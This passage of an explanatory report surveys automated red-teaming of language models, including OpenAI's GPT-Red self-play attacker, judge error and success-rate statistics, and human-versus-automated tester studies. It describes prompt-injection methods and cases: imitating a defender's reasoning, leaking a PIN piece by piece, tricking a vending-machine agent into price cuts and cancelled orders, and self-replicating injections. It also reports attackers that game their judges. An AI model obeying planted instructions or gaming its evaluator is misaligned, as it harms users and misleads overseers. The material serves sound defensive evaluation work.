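| Earlier method that penalises repetition | 69% | 0.21 |
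| Rewarded for success and closeness to varied examples | 89% | 0.31 |
| Also rewarded for difference | 86% | 0.38 |
| Also rewarded for difference, in style only | 79% | 0.48 |

The last attacker succeeded 17 percentage points less often than the one rewarded for success, but its attacks were almost ten times as varied. This is a good tradeoff for a developer who wants to find many weaknesses.

But "success" in the table means that an automatic filter rated the reply as unsafe. When the judge checked whether the reply met the attacker's assigned goal, the last two attackers succeeded only 3% of the time. They had mostly learned to elicit replies that the filter would flag, largely regardless of the goal. This did not happen with indirect prompt injection, where the only test of success was a question specific to the goal, and the last attacker succeeded in 35% of attempts, with a variety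 of 0.62. Measures of variety can mislead too. Beutel and colleagues found that attacks by the earlier method in the table looked fairly uniform to a human reader, despite its higher variety score.

Later work has kept searches varied in other ways. In their evolutionary search, Nasr and colleagues sorted stored attempts into a grid by length and diversity, and kept only the best attempt in each cell. Short attacks are then compared only with other short attacks, so a very successful long attack cannot replace a short one.

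Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, also required a search to cover different kinds of failure. They defined coverage as the share of six categories, including data leaks and misuse of tools, in which at least one attack passed a threshold, so a hundred versions of one jailbreak would cover only a sixth. Their program found 47 confirmed problems in the open model GPT-OSS-20B, compared with 23 for another automated method with the same budget. They tested only this fairly small model, using a detector they built themselves, so the advantage may not hold on other models or with other detectors.

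### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, gets much of its variety from its opponents. OpenAI trained it through self-play, in which an attacker and several defending models learn at the same time. According to Wallace and colleagues, each round works as follows:

1. The training program chooses a task, a defender and a place for the attacker's text, such as the body of one email.
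2. It gives GPT-Red a goal, such as getting the defender to send an access key to an outside address. GPT-Red usually also sees the user's latest message and the original text that it will replace.
3. GPT-Red drafts attacks and tries them on the defender. It sees the judges' comments, sometimes everything the defender did, and often the token probabilities.
4. GPT-Red submits one final attack. Programs and language models check that it follows the rules, and an invalid attack earns nothing.
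5. The defender carries out its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack reaches its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The defender has to complete the task because otherwise it could learn to ignore every email and web page, which would make it safe but useless. The check in step 4 prevents a similar shortcut by the attacker. For example, GPT-Red may change one search result but not the search tool, because a real outsider could not change the tool.

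OpenAI built most of these exercises from tasks it already used to train its models' ordinary abilities, including web research, email, programming and operating a computer from screenshots. This gave it a large supply of realistic tasks without writing each attack scenario by hand. GPT-Red also trained on jailbreaks, which were scored by how close the model's reply came to the most harmful possible answer. OpenAI rejected attacks that already contained the forbidden material and only asked the model to translate it, because the answer would give the attacker no new information.

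In smaller trial runs, the attacker's success rate repeatedly fell when the defender learned to resist a strategy and rose again when the attacker found another. Early attacks told the model to ignore its instructions. Later ones imitated the defender's own reasoning, so that the defender treated the planted text as something it had already decided. Ye and colleagues found this weakness independently, as described earlier. Attackers from late in training were also better against earlier defenders, which suggests they had learned more than the quirks of their latest opponent.

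With only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow type of attack. OpenAI used many defenders with different strengths so that no single trick would work on all of them. In one experiment, an early version of the attacker trained against nine fixed models. Many of the attacks it found for one model failed on the others, which suggests that it had targeted each model's particular weaknesses.

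GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5, and its training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent commercial models. OpenAI describes this training run as the largest documented for safety. Few other organisations could afford to repeat it.

### Tests on unfamiliar tasks

OpenAI tested whether GPT-Red had learned a general skill by having it attack a programming agent based on GPT-5.4 mini in ten data-leak scenarios it had not trained on. GPT-Red could choose the order of the scenarios and use what it learned in one in the next. GPT-5.5 attacked the same agent with the same tools, and each attacker had three separate runs. The two did about equally well on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stopped making progress while GPT-Red solved harder ones.

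GPT-Red is a further-trained version of GPT-5.5, so the difference is good evidence that the extra training helped. But the test used only ten tasks, which OpenAI wrote itself, and one fairly small target model.

GPT-Red also learned to search systematically. In one exercise, a defender had to keep a four-digit PIN secret. Guessing whole PINs could take up to 10,000 attempts, but GPT-Red obtained answers that each narrowed the range. If each answer leaves a tenth of the possibilities, four answers are enough. A tester who checks only whether a model prints the full secret would miss this kind of leak.

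OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a live AI agent that runs a vending machine in the company's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation and then attacked the real agent, which accepted a false claim that a message came from a trusted administrator. GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. On a copy of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, GPT-Red succeeded in more scenarios than human testers.

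### The effect on GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's main purpose was to make its own models more resistant to attack. It had already used weaker versions of GPT-Red to train several earlier models. GPT-5.6's training included prompt injections generated by the finished GPT-Red, but GPT-5.6 was not one of GPT-Red's opponents in self-play.

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had one-sixth as many failures on the company's hardest direct prompt injection benchmark as its best commercial model from four months earlier. It also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. OpenAI says that the model's ordinary abilities did not suffer and that it did not become more likely to refuse legitimate requests.

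These figures come from OpenAI, and outsiders can't repeat the tests because the company keeps GPT-Red internal to prevent criminals from using it. The announcement does not name the earlier model, and a ratio alone does not show how often the new one fails, since a drop from 60% to 10% and a drop from 6% to 1% are both sixfold improvements. The 0.05% is an average over all of GPT-Red's attempts, so it could hide a few situations in which the model fails much more often.

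Harder tests produced higher failure rates. In one, Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also tested it on whole sets of tasks held back from training, including all agentic programming. The model's success rate was above 50% across these tests and reached 89%. Some failures may be scoring errors, but the model clearly resists unfamiliar, stronger attacks less well than the 0.05% failure rate suggests.

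OpenAI also let GPT-Red attack each recent model on its copy of the Arena, and fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* puts the rate at about 3.8% for stronger injections and notes that many would succeed over hundreds or thousands of attempts. By the earlier formula for repeated attempts, a 3.8% success rate gives an attacker an even chance of succeeding at least once in 18 independent attempts. OpenAI ran this test without its products' other safeguards, so a real attacker should find it harder.

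It is hard to tell how much of the improvement is due to GPT-Red, because successive models differ in many ways besides the attacks in their training. The best evidence comes from one of the smaller trial runs, in which Wallace and colleagues trained a small GPT-5 model against three kinds of attacker: one that did not learn, one that did not learn but could test its drafts on the defender, and one that learned through self-play. The defender improved fastest and became most resistant when trained against the self-play attacker.

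There is also reason to expect self-play to work better than training on a fixed collection of attacks. Nasr and colleagues broke three defences that relied on such training. They note that in image recognition, training produced real resistance only when an attacker searched for new attacks throughout. Even then, the resistance covered only the kinds of attack the attacker could find.

A model that resists GPT-Red may still be vulnerable to a different attacker. The most impressive gain was against imitations of the model's own reasoning, where GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. But OpenAI took the test attacks from an attacker it had trained itself, and an early version of GPT-Red had already found the strategy, so GPT-5.6's training probably covered it well. GPT-Red has had less practice with images, long conversations and jailbreaks, so its failure to break a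 model in those areas would be weaker evidence of safety. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human-written attacks that OpenAI reran from the Arena, but the people who wrote them had no chance to adapt to the new model.

*OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) describes another type of attack that GPT-Red found, which OpenAI disclosed on 25 September 2026. In simulations, agents that read a planted instruction copied it into their own emails and files, where other agents could read it, so the instruction could spread like a computer worm. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulations and plans to train future models to resist such attacks.

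## Judging an attack and interpreting success rates

A success rate is calculated from a judge's verdicts, so it is only as accurate as those verdicts. It also depends on whether testers count attempts or whole scenarios, which can give very different rates from the same log.

### Three kinds of judge

A programmed check looks for a specific event, such as a planted code from another patient's record appearing in an email to an outside address. This works well for leaks because the testers know in advance which information must not get out. The check takes few resources to run and always returns the same result for the same output, but it can miss anything its author did not foresee. Nasr and colleagues found that AgentDojo's automatic check sometimes failed during their human competition, and they appointed people to decide appeals.

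A program of this kind can't determine whether instructions for making a poison would work. For harmful content, testers usually have a language model apply written criteria. The model may be a general one prompted for the task or a classifier trained for it. It can grade thousands of replies quickly, but it makes mistakes.

People with the right expertise are the best judges of unusual or technical content, but they are slow and expensive. A sensible arrangement is to have a model judge every reply and people check a sample, including replies the model passed as harmless. For agents, testers can use a program to check the action and a model to judge the reply, as the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena did.

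The criteria for success matter as much as the judge. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), human labellers counted partial compliance as harmful, even if the instructions would have failed in practice. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) also treats partly successful attacks as successes. In their test of Anthropic's filters, Sharma and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the answer scored at least half as high as an unrestricted model's. Only this stricter rule comes close to measuring how much help the attacker got.

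### How often model judges are wrong

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges on 596 answers that people had already labelled. One was a classifier trained to recognise harmful answers, and the others were small general models with a short written question. The numbers of flagged answers below follow from Gao's percentages:

| Judge | Answers flagged as harmful | Flags that were right | Harmful answers found |
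|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | about 270 (45%) | – | – |
| HarmBench classifier | about 315 (53%) | 84% | 97% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | about 216 (36%) | 81% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | about 50 (8%) | 94% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | about 18 (3%) | 89% | 6% |

A tester could therefore report a success rate of 3% or 53% for the same answers. Larger models would probably do better, and Gao did not try to improve the wording of the question.

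More elaborate judges still make errors, and their error rates vary by subject. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) combined three automated evaluators, which agreed with human labels on 89% of 600 answers. The evaluators wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers and missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks. They missed 33% in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity, so comparing measured success rates between the two subjects would make biology look safer than it is.

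Judges seem to do better when they can see what an agent did. In *SynChain* (2026), a model that read agents' execution logs agreed with people on 96 of 100 runs, and all four errors were false alarms. The paper reports no evidence of systematic error from a statistical test (p = 0.125). But that is the lowest p-value possible in that test with four disagreements, so it could not have detected a bias.

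The most pessimistic results come from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which collected 6,642 human labels and found that judges did only slightly better than chance. The HarmBench classifier agreed with people on 90% of answers in Gao's test, but here it was right as little as 45% of the time on some attacks. The results differ largely because the two tests used different kinds of answers. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people labelled only outputs that another judge had already flagged, which excluded nearly all the obvious refusals. The researchers also balanced harmful and harmless outputs for the main accuracy test. The result therefore applies to difficult cases, not to every output a judge scores. But when most attacks fail, the difficult cases largely determine the success rate.

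By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of the flagged outputs harmful, or 22%. The text puts the share at 78%, but its description of the ratings supports the counts. Using several judges did not solve the problem, because sometimes almost all of them agreed on the wrong answer.

### Attackers that learn to satisfy the judge

An automated attacker that uses a judge's score to choose its next attempt will exploit the judge's errors as readily as the target's weaknesses. Nasr and colleagues saw this when they trained an attacker against StruQ, a defence against prompt injection. The attacker had to make the model output a chosen phrase, and its score depended on how probable the phrase became. It learned to repeat a string many times, which raised the score because language models tend to continue repetition. The higher score was not meaningful evidence about the defence. The researchers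 checked all their attacks by hand to keep such cases out of their results.

A judge's errors can raise an attack's measured success rate even if the attack doesn't learn to exploit them. Best-of-N tries randomly altered versions of a request, up to 10,000 per request in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, and keeps the output a judge rates most harmful. Each extra output is another chance for the judge to wrongly flag a harmless output. In one of the paper's comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before correction for such errors and the lowest afterwards. The paper recommends collecting several flagged outputs for each goal instead of stopping at the first.

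Testers can also use one judge to guide the search and a different one to give the final verdict. In *ATTCK-R* (2026), an automated jailbreak study, the same judge does both, so a judging error that misleads the attacker can also count as a success. The three models considered for the role differed widely, with F1 scores of 86%, 66% and 62% on 279 human-labelled conversations. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of violations found.

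### Counting attempts or scenarios

Suppose testers make 100 attempts in each of 10 scenarios and succeed once in each of six. Their success rate is 0.6% per attempt (6 of 1,000) but 60% per scenario (6 of 10). The per-scenario rate describes what an attacker can achieve with 100 attempts.

The scenario figure means little without the budget of 100 attempts per scenario. If each success was equally likely to come at any point in those attempts, testers who stopped after ten would have broken only 6% of scenarios on average. The figure is also less precise than the 1,000 total attempts suggest, because there are only ten scenarios. If they are a random sample of the situations the testers care about, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 88%.

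In Nasr and colleagues' competition, success rates per submission were often below 5%, yet at least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios the researchers later analysed.

### How a judge's errors distort the rate

Suppose 1% of attempts succeed, and a judge catches 90% of the successes but wrongly flags 2% of the failures. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 succeed, and the judge flags 90 of them along with 198 of the 9,900 failures. The tester counts 288 flags and reports a success rate of about 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate. Only 90 of the 288 flags, or 31%, are correct.

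Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the general formula:

reported rate = catch rate × true rate + false-flag rate × (1 − true rate)

The same judge can overstate a low success rate and understate a high one. With the error rates from *AI Security Leaderboard*, a true rate of 1% would appear as 3%, and one of 50% as 39%. A single margin of error is therefore misleading. *ATTCK-R* estimates that its judge counts 12% of failed attacks as successes and misses 15% of successful ones, and it reports a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. By the formula, the error is that small only if the true rate is between about 35% and 54%. A true rate of 5% would appear as almost 16%.

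A tester who knows the judge's error rates can rearrange the formula:

true rate = (reported rate − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

In the first example, this gives (2.88% − 2%) / (90% − 2%) = 1%. Gao recommends a simpler correction, multiplying the reported rate by the share of flags that are correct, but that share depends on how common successes are. For the HarmBench classifier, the share was 84% on data in which 45% of the answers were harmful. It would fall to about 6% if only 1% were harmful and the classifier's error rates stayed the same.

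False flags distort scenario counts even more. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of failed attacks has an 87% chance of flagging at least one of 100 independent failed attacks. With 100 such attacks per scenario, a model that resisted every attack would seem to have been broken in nearly nine out of ten scenarios. When there are few flags, the simplest remedy is to have a person check them all.

### When no attack succeeds

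As in the clinic's retest, a clean result only puts an upper limit on the true rate. The general formula for n independent attempts that all fail is

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of 300 attempts succeeds, the testers can claim with 95% confidence that the true success rate is no higher than 0.99%. They can quickly estimate this upper limit by dividing 3 by the number of attempts, which gives 1% here.

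The bound assumes that the judge misses nothing. If it misses 23.6% of successes, as in *AI Security Leaderboard*, the bound on the true rate rises to 1.3%. It also assumes independence, which is doubtful if the 300 prompts are variations on 30 templates. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others too. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a standard correction:

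effective number = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results within a template. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the 300 prompts are worth about 158, and the bound rises to roughly 1.9%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends a statistical model of the clusters for the reported bound.

### When two success rates can be compared

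Researchers often use success rates to claim that one model is safer than another or that one attack is stronger. Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft argue that the evidence often doesn't support these claims. They compare the problem to a medical trial that reports two-year survival for one treatment and three-year survival for another. Both figures can be accurate, but comparing them doesn't show which treatment is better.

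They regard a measured success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. To define that probability, testers have to specify what counts as a success, which goals they are sampling from, and what the attacker knows and may do. Two rates are comparable if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing ("conceptual coherence") and the test measures them accurately ("measurement validity"). The probabilities may not be worth comparing if one attack had more attempts, and the accuracy of the test depends on the prompts and the judge.

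Their main example of the first problem is a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, which reported that varying a model's text-generation settings met 89% of harmful goals on Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for the gradient method GCG. But Huang's method generated 392 outputs for each goal and used the most promising one, while GCG had a single output. By the formula for repeated attempts, if each output has a 1% chance of meeting a goal, 392 outputs have a 98% chance of meeting it at least once.

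Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with 49 outputs for each prompt at each setting. The success rate for a single output stayed near 20% at most settings, but the share of prompts with at least one success rose with the temperature, which controls how random the output is.

The two measures can differ because an average doesn't show how the successes are spread, as in the earlier example of the 200 secrets. Suppose 100 prompts have an average success rate of 20%. If 20 of them always succeed and the rest never do, generating 49 outputs per prompt finds no more successful prompts than generating one. If every prompt succeeds 20% of the time, nearly all of them succeed at least once in 49 outputs.

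Chouldechova and colleagues also tested whether elaborate jailbreaks work better than repeating the plain question. Chu and colleagues had earlier compared 17 jailbreak methods on Llama 2 7B Chat, with about 50 attempts per question. The best method succeeded on 88% of questions, and most stayed below 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues asked the same model 160 of those questions without any jailbreak, 50 times each at a high temperature, and got at least one success on 83% of them.

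Some of the questions that Chu and colleagues classed as harmful were harmless, such as one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten questions about political activities and judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering seven might break it, and answering two would not. The success rate of over 80% that Chu and colleagues reported for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is therefore poor evidence that the models broke the policy.

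A judge can also make different errors on different models. Suppose two models both fail 50% of the time and the judge classifies 80% of each model's outputs correctly. If it catches 76% of the first model's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its safe outputs, the measured failure rate is 46%. If it catches 90% of the second model's failures and wrongly flags 30% of its safe outputs, the measured rate is 60%. In a study by Andriushchenko and colleagues, the choice of judge reversed a ranking. A rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%.

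These examples show that the problems are real and can be large. But Chouldechova and colleagues chose them from well-known papers, mostly on models from 2023 and 2024. They did not count how many published comparisons fail their conditions, so the claim that this happens "often" is plausible but unmeasured.

Judge errors may also have inflated the 83% result. Text generated at a high temperature can be erratic, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* names distorted output as one reason judges fail. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers, 50 independent harmless answers to the same question have a 64% chance of producing at least one false flag. The experiment shows that a jailbreak should be compared with plain repetition, but it doesn't show that plain repetition produced harmful answers to 83% of the questions.

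A comparison that meets both conditions is valid, but one that falls short can still be informative. If GCG had won with one output against 392, the unequal budgets would have made the result more convincing. Similarly, if a judge has the same error rates on two models and is more likely to label a real success as a success than a failure as one, it will on average rank the models correctly and only shrink the gap between them. A developer comparing two versions of a model can therefore learn something from an imperfect judge, as long as the update hasn't changed the style of the replies enough to alter the judge's error rates.

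### How much a clean result can prove

Kaur, of APIsec Research Labs, accepts these criticisms but rejects the conclusion that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless. The paper calculates how far a result should shift a tester's belief between two possible failure rates. For a test with no failures,

evidence ratio = [(1 − higher rate) / (1 − lower rate)]^n

After a test with no failures, a tester can compare two possible failure rates by dividing the probability of that result at the higher rate by its probability at the lower rate. The tester then multiplies the prior odds of the higher rate by this ratio. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the possible rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result on all 520 gives a ratio of 0.07, so a tester who thought both rates equally likely would now put the chance of the higher one at about 7%. A clean result on the same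 number of prompts is weaker evidence when failures are rarer. If the possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77 and the chance falls only from 50% to 44%.

The number of prompts needed grows in proportion as the failure gets rarer. In this table, the lower rate is always half the higher one:

| Required strength of a clean result | Higher rate 1% | Higher rate 0.1% | Higher rate 0.01% |
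|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts the odds of the higher rate by half | 138 prompts | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Would occur less than 5% of the time at the higher rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Cuts the odds of the higher rate to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |

Kaur bases the required strength of evidence on how bad each mistake would be. Someone who starts with even odds that a model is unsafe, and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, needs to cut those odds to a hundredth. That takes 915 prompts at a rate of 1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

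A skilled attacker can provide stronger evidence with fewer trials. Suppose a red-teaming campaign would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. One failed campaign then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe to a ninth of their previous value. If the campaign would break the acceptable model 85% of the time, a failure cuts the odds only to two-thirds. A high success rate therefore doesn't make a test informative unless the test also distinguishes unsafe models from acceptable ones.

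When an expert sends 100 prompts, each based on the last reply, the whole campaign counts as one trial. To estimate how often the campaign would break an unsafe model, testers can run it on a model they know to be unsafe. Kaur notes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report this rate.

### Kaur's audit of current practice

Kaur applied the formulas to eight test sets with up to 2,100 prompts. Seven are large enough for a clean result to meet the table's 5% standard if the true failure rate is 1%, but none is large enough if the rate is 0.1%. At that lower rate, AdvBench would show no failures 59% of the time.

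Comparing two models takes more data. None of the sets had an 80% chance of detecting a reduction from 1% to 0.5%. AdvBench had a 23% chance, and reaching 80% would require about 3,700 prompts per model.

The audit uses only the size of each test set, and Kaur assumed the failure rates. One of the eight sets tests whether models refuse safe requests, and another is a multiple-choice quiz. The results therefore show what tests of these sizes could detect, not how well the sets measure harm.

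Kaur also reviewed nine documents that developers published with their models, from GPT-4 and Claude 2 to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Only one result, for Claude 2, included exact counts of both failures and trials. The model gave a reply more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. But Anthropic had sampled five replies per prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 replies were harmful, so readers can't calculate the failure rate per reply. The full audit of these documents is separate work, and newer system cards may be more complete.

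Kaur's claim that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure, if failures are common enough, is easy to misread. It holds for 520 prompts and possible failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, but both results then favor the lower rate, because a model with the higher rate would fail about five times on average. If the lower rate is always half the higher, the two results favor different rates only when the higher rate is below about 0.27%, and the single failure is the stronger evidence only when it is below 0.13%. These calculations concern average rates, and a clinic that sees one leak in 520 attempts still needs to repair it.

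The formulas also use the judge's verdicts without correcting for errors. Kaur defines the failure rate by the scoring rule in use, so if a judge that misses a third of biology jailbreaks flags nothing, the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers is higher than the bound on the rate of flagged answers.

### Gaps that more data cannot close

A larger test solves the problem of sample size, but it can still miss the requests that cause failures if its prompts differ from what the model receives in use. Kaur compared the benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user questions. The benchmark prompts had an average text similarity of about 0.18 with one another but only about 0.06 with the real questions. This comparison covers only ordinary conversations, and attackers' prompts might resemble the benchmarks much more closely. Kaur knows of no large public collection that would settle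 the question.

Even with a longer fixed list, the model may have learned to refuse those wordings without becoming safer in general. Repeating the test also won't help if the model can recognise it and behaves differently in it.

More data would in principle help with very rare failures, but collecting enough soon becomes impractical. Suppose testers can run at most 100,000 prompts and see no failures. For any failure rate below about 0.0014%, that result lowers the odds of that rate, relative to a rate half as high, by less than half. Kaur argues that developers should then rely on other kinds of evidence. For leaks, a restriction enforced by ordinary software, such as the one on the clinic's email tool, may provide that evidence.

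### What a report must state

Chouldechova and colleagues ask testers to define what they are measuring, check that the prompts fit that definition, and report the judge's error rates for each model and attack. Kaur adds a template with more than 20 entries, including the number of independent trials and the claim the result supports. A small organisation may not manage all of them, but without the main ones a reader can't interpret the rate. If the ten scenarios in the earlier example had tested the clinic's booking assistant, the report might contain these entries:

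| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Failure tested | The assistant emails another patient's details outside the clinic |
| Attacker | An outsider who uses only the public upload form and knows the safeguards |
| Budget | 100 attempts per scenario, each based on the results so far |
| Successes | 6 of 1,000 attempts; 6 of 10 scenarios |
| Judge | A search for planted codes; a person checked every flag and read 200 unflagged emails |
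| Independent trials | 10 scenarios, since attempts within a scenario build on one another |
| Uncertainty | 26% to 88% of similar scenarios, at 95% confidence |
| Not tested | Letters in other languages; the search cache |

To compare this result with that of a later version of the assistant, the clinic should use the same scenarios, attacker knowledge, budget and rule for what counts as a failure. It should also let the attacker search again instead of only replaying the six successful letters.

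## Studies that compare human and automated testers

Four studies have measured how often people and automated attackers succeed, with conflicting results. People did better in a 2024 study and, as a group, in an October 2025 study. Automated attackers did better in a public practice platform's logs from February 2024 to March 2025 and in OpenAI's July 2026 test of GPT-Red. The studies differed in their targets, in how much time and feedback attackers got, and in how they counted success.

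### Conversations against single messages

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared experienced human testers with six automated attacks. The goal was to get four versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to answer 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set. Each version had a different published defence.

The people worked in an ordinary chat window and could hold a whole conversation with the model. Up to three of them tried each request, separately and for no more than 30 minutes each. Nearly all had already tested at least three leading models before release. The automated attacks had to fit everything into one message, although two of them could use the model's gradients, which the people could not see. These are the shares of requests that the attackers got the model to answer:

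| Defence | People | Best automated attack | At least one of the six automated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DeRTa | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| Cygnet | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |

In this table, only LAT and Cygnet fit the paper's headline claim that people had success rates above 70% against defences where automated attacks had single-digit rates. People stayed well below 70% against RR, and DeRTa was already weak against automated attacks. The Cygnet row is less reliable than the others. Because Cygnet is a closed system, Li and colleagues took its automated results from a paper by Cygnet's developers and warn against comparing them directly with their own human results.

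The larger problem is that the human testers also had more turns than the programs. The successful conversations that the researchers published contain an average of 5.4 messages, so the testers made good use of the extra turns. An automated multi-turn attack called Crescendo already existed, but Li and colleagues left it out because its code was not yet public. The study therefore shows that automated single-message tests missed many failures, but not whether a program with the same number of turns would have missed them too.

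Whatever the reason for the gap, the automated attacks made RR and LAT look about equally safe, at 8.3% and 10.0%, but people broke LAT much more often than RR. A developer who compared the two using only the automated results would have missed this difference.

The researchers also tested a model whose developers had tried to remove dangerous biological knowledge. The human testers had no technical experience in biosecurity and found the 30-minute limit too short, so the researchers dropped it and ended the test after 240 hours of work in total. The testers again did better than the automated attacks, recovering answers to 22 of 43 questions (51.2%), compared with 25.6% for the six automated attacks combined. Each recovered answer took about 11 hours of work on average, which few organisations could afford for a large test.

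### Manual and automated work on Crucible

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a free practice platform from Dreadnode. The platform offered 30 challenges built on language models, such as getting a model to reveal protected information. Users could type prompts into a chat page or write a program to send them.

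The researchers counted user-challenge pairs. A pair covers everything one user did on one challenge, and it counts as a success if the user eventually solved it. Pairs with any automation succeeded 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for purely manual ones. Only 347 of roughly 6,600 pairs involved automation, and they split as follows:

| Method | Pairs | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Automation only | 160 | 76.9% |
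| Automation and manual work | 187 | 63.1% |
| Manual work only | about 6,300 | 47.6% |

The group that combined manual and automated methods probably contains more of the hard cases, so the first two rows are not evidence that manual work makes automation less effective. A user who solves a challenge by hand in five minutes has no reason to write a program. Those who combined the methods may often have turned to automation because they had already failed to solve the challenge by hand.

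"Automation only" still involved a person, who had to write the program and choose what it would try. Crucible therefore compares two ways people can work, whereas the other three studies compare people with an attacker that writes its own attacks.

Users chose their own method, and those who could automate an attack may also have known more about language models. Mulla and colleagues plotted the manual and automated success rates for each challenge separately, and automation had the higher rate on most of them. This makes it less likely that automation did better only because its users picked easier challenges, but it doesn't rule out a difference in skill.

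The logs did not record whether a user had chosen a manual or automated method, so the researchers had to infer it. They divided the attempts into sessions and began with simple rules. A session with more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 within a minute, counted as automated, and one with ten or fewer counted as manual. They then used a classifier and two language models to help classify the less obvious sessions. Claude 3.7 identified 580 automated sessions, while GPT-4o identified 881.

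These rules confound automation with persistence. A visitor who types six prompts without success and leaves counts as a manual failure, whereas anyone classified as automated under the 1,000-request rule has made a serious effort. There were probably many casual visitors, since the median user sent only 18 prompts in total. Users who solved an easy challenge in a few prompts count as manual successes, which biases the comparison in the opposite direction. It is unclear which effect is larger.

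Whether success is counted per query or per challenge matters even more. Only 1.97% of queries succeeded, but users eventually solved 48.79% of the challenges they tried. One very hard challenge received 55,201 queries, over a quarter of the total, and 0.03% of them succeeded. Without it, about 2.6% of queries would have succeeded. Counting queries would also penalise automated testers. If a program solves a challenge on its thousandth prompt and a person solves it on the twentieth, their success rates per query are 0.1% and 5%, even though both found the weakness.

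Successful manual users were often faster, by a factor of 5.2, especially on some challenges that required creative reasoning. The researchers measured the time from the first attempt to the solution, including breaks and any time users spent writing programs between attempts.

### A crowd, its best member and one search

For their October 2025 paper, Nasr and colleagues ran a human competition and an evolutionary search, in which a language model rewrites its best previous attacks. The two had 29 scenarios in common, each combining an agent's task, a model and, in many cases, a defence. In each scenario, at least one human participant succeeded. The search succeeded in 20 of them (69%) within its limit of 800 queries per scenario.

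The results are quite different for individuals. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

A difference of two scenarios is too small to rank the best participant above the search. For example, if the participant beat five scenarios that the search did not, and the search beat three that the participant did not, a split at least that uneven would occur in about 73% of sets of eight fair coin tosses. The 29 scenarios are also not independent samples of agent behaviour, because the organisers chose one task for each defence and repeated it with several models.

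Both sides might have done better under other conditions. The search had only one run per scenario, and its results varied greatly between runs. The participants spread their effort unevenly, which the scoring encouraged. A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus its length in tokens, and the shortest one in each challenge won $200. A participant could therefore gain more by shortening an attack that already worked than by breaking another scenario.

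### GPT-Red and the people in the Arena

OpenAI trained GPT-Red, an automated attacker, by having it compete with defending models. To compare it with people, OpenAI used its own copy of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a public competition in which participants planted text in emails, web pages and files. The target was GPT-5.1. OpenAI removed the human-written attacks and had GPT-Red write new ones for the same places. In its announcement, OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%.

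The 13% is hard to reconcile with the original competition, where participants must have broken GPT-5.1 in at least 13 of the 41 scenarios, or 32%. This minimum comes from a collection of successful attacks that Dziemian and colleagues assembled later, which includes at most nine per scenario for each model. It contains 109 attacks that had worked on GPT-5.1, and 12 scenarios could account for only 108. The true share may be higher, because the organisers added GPT-5.1 partway through and did not make it available in all 41 scenarios.

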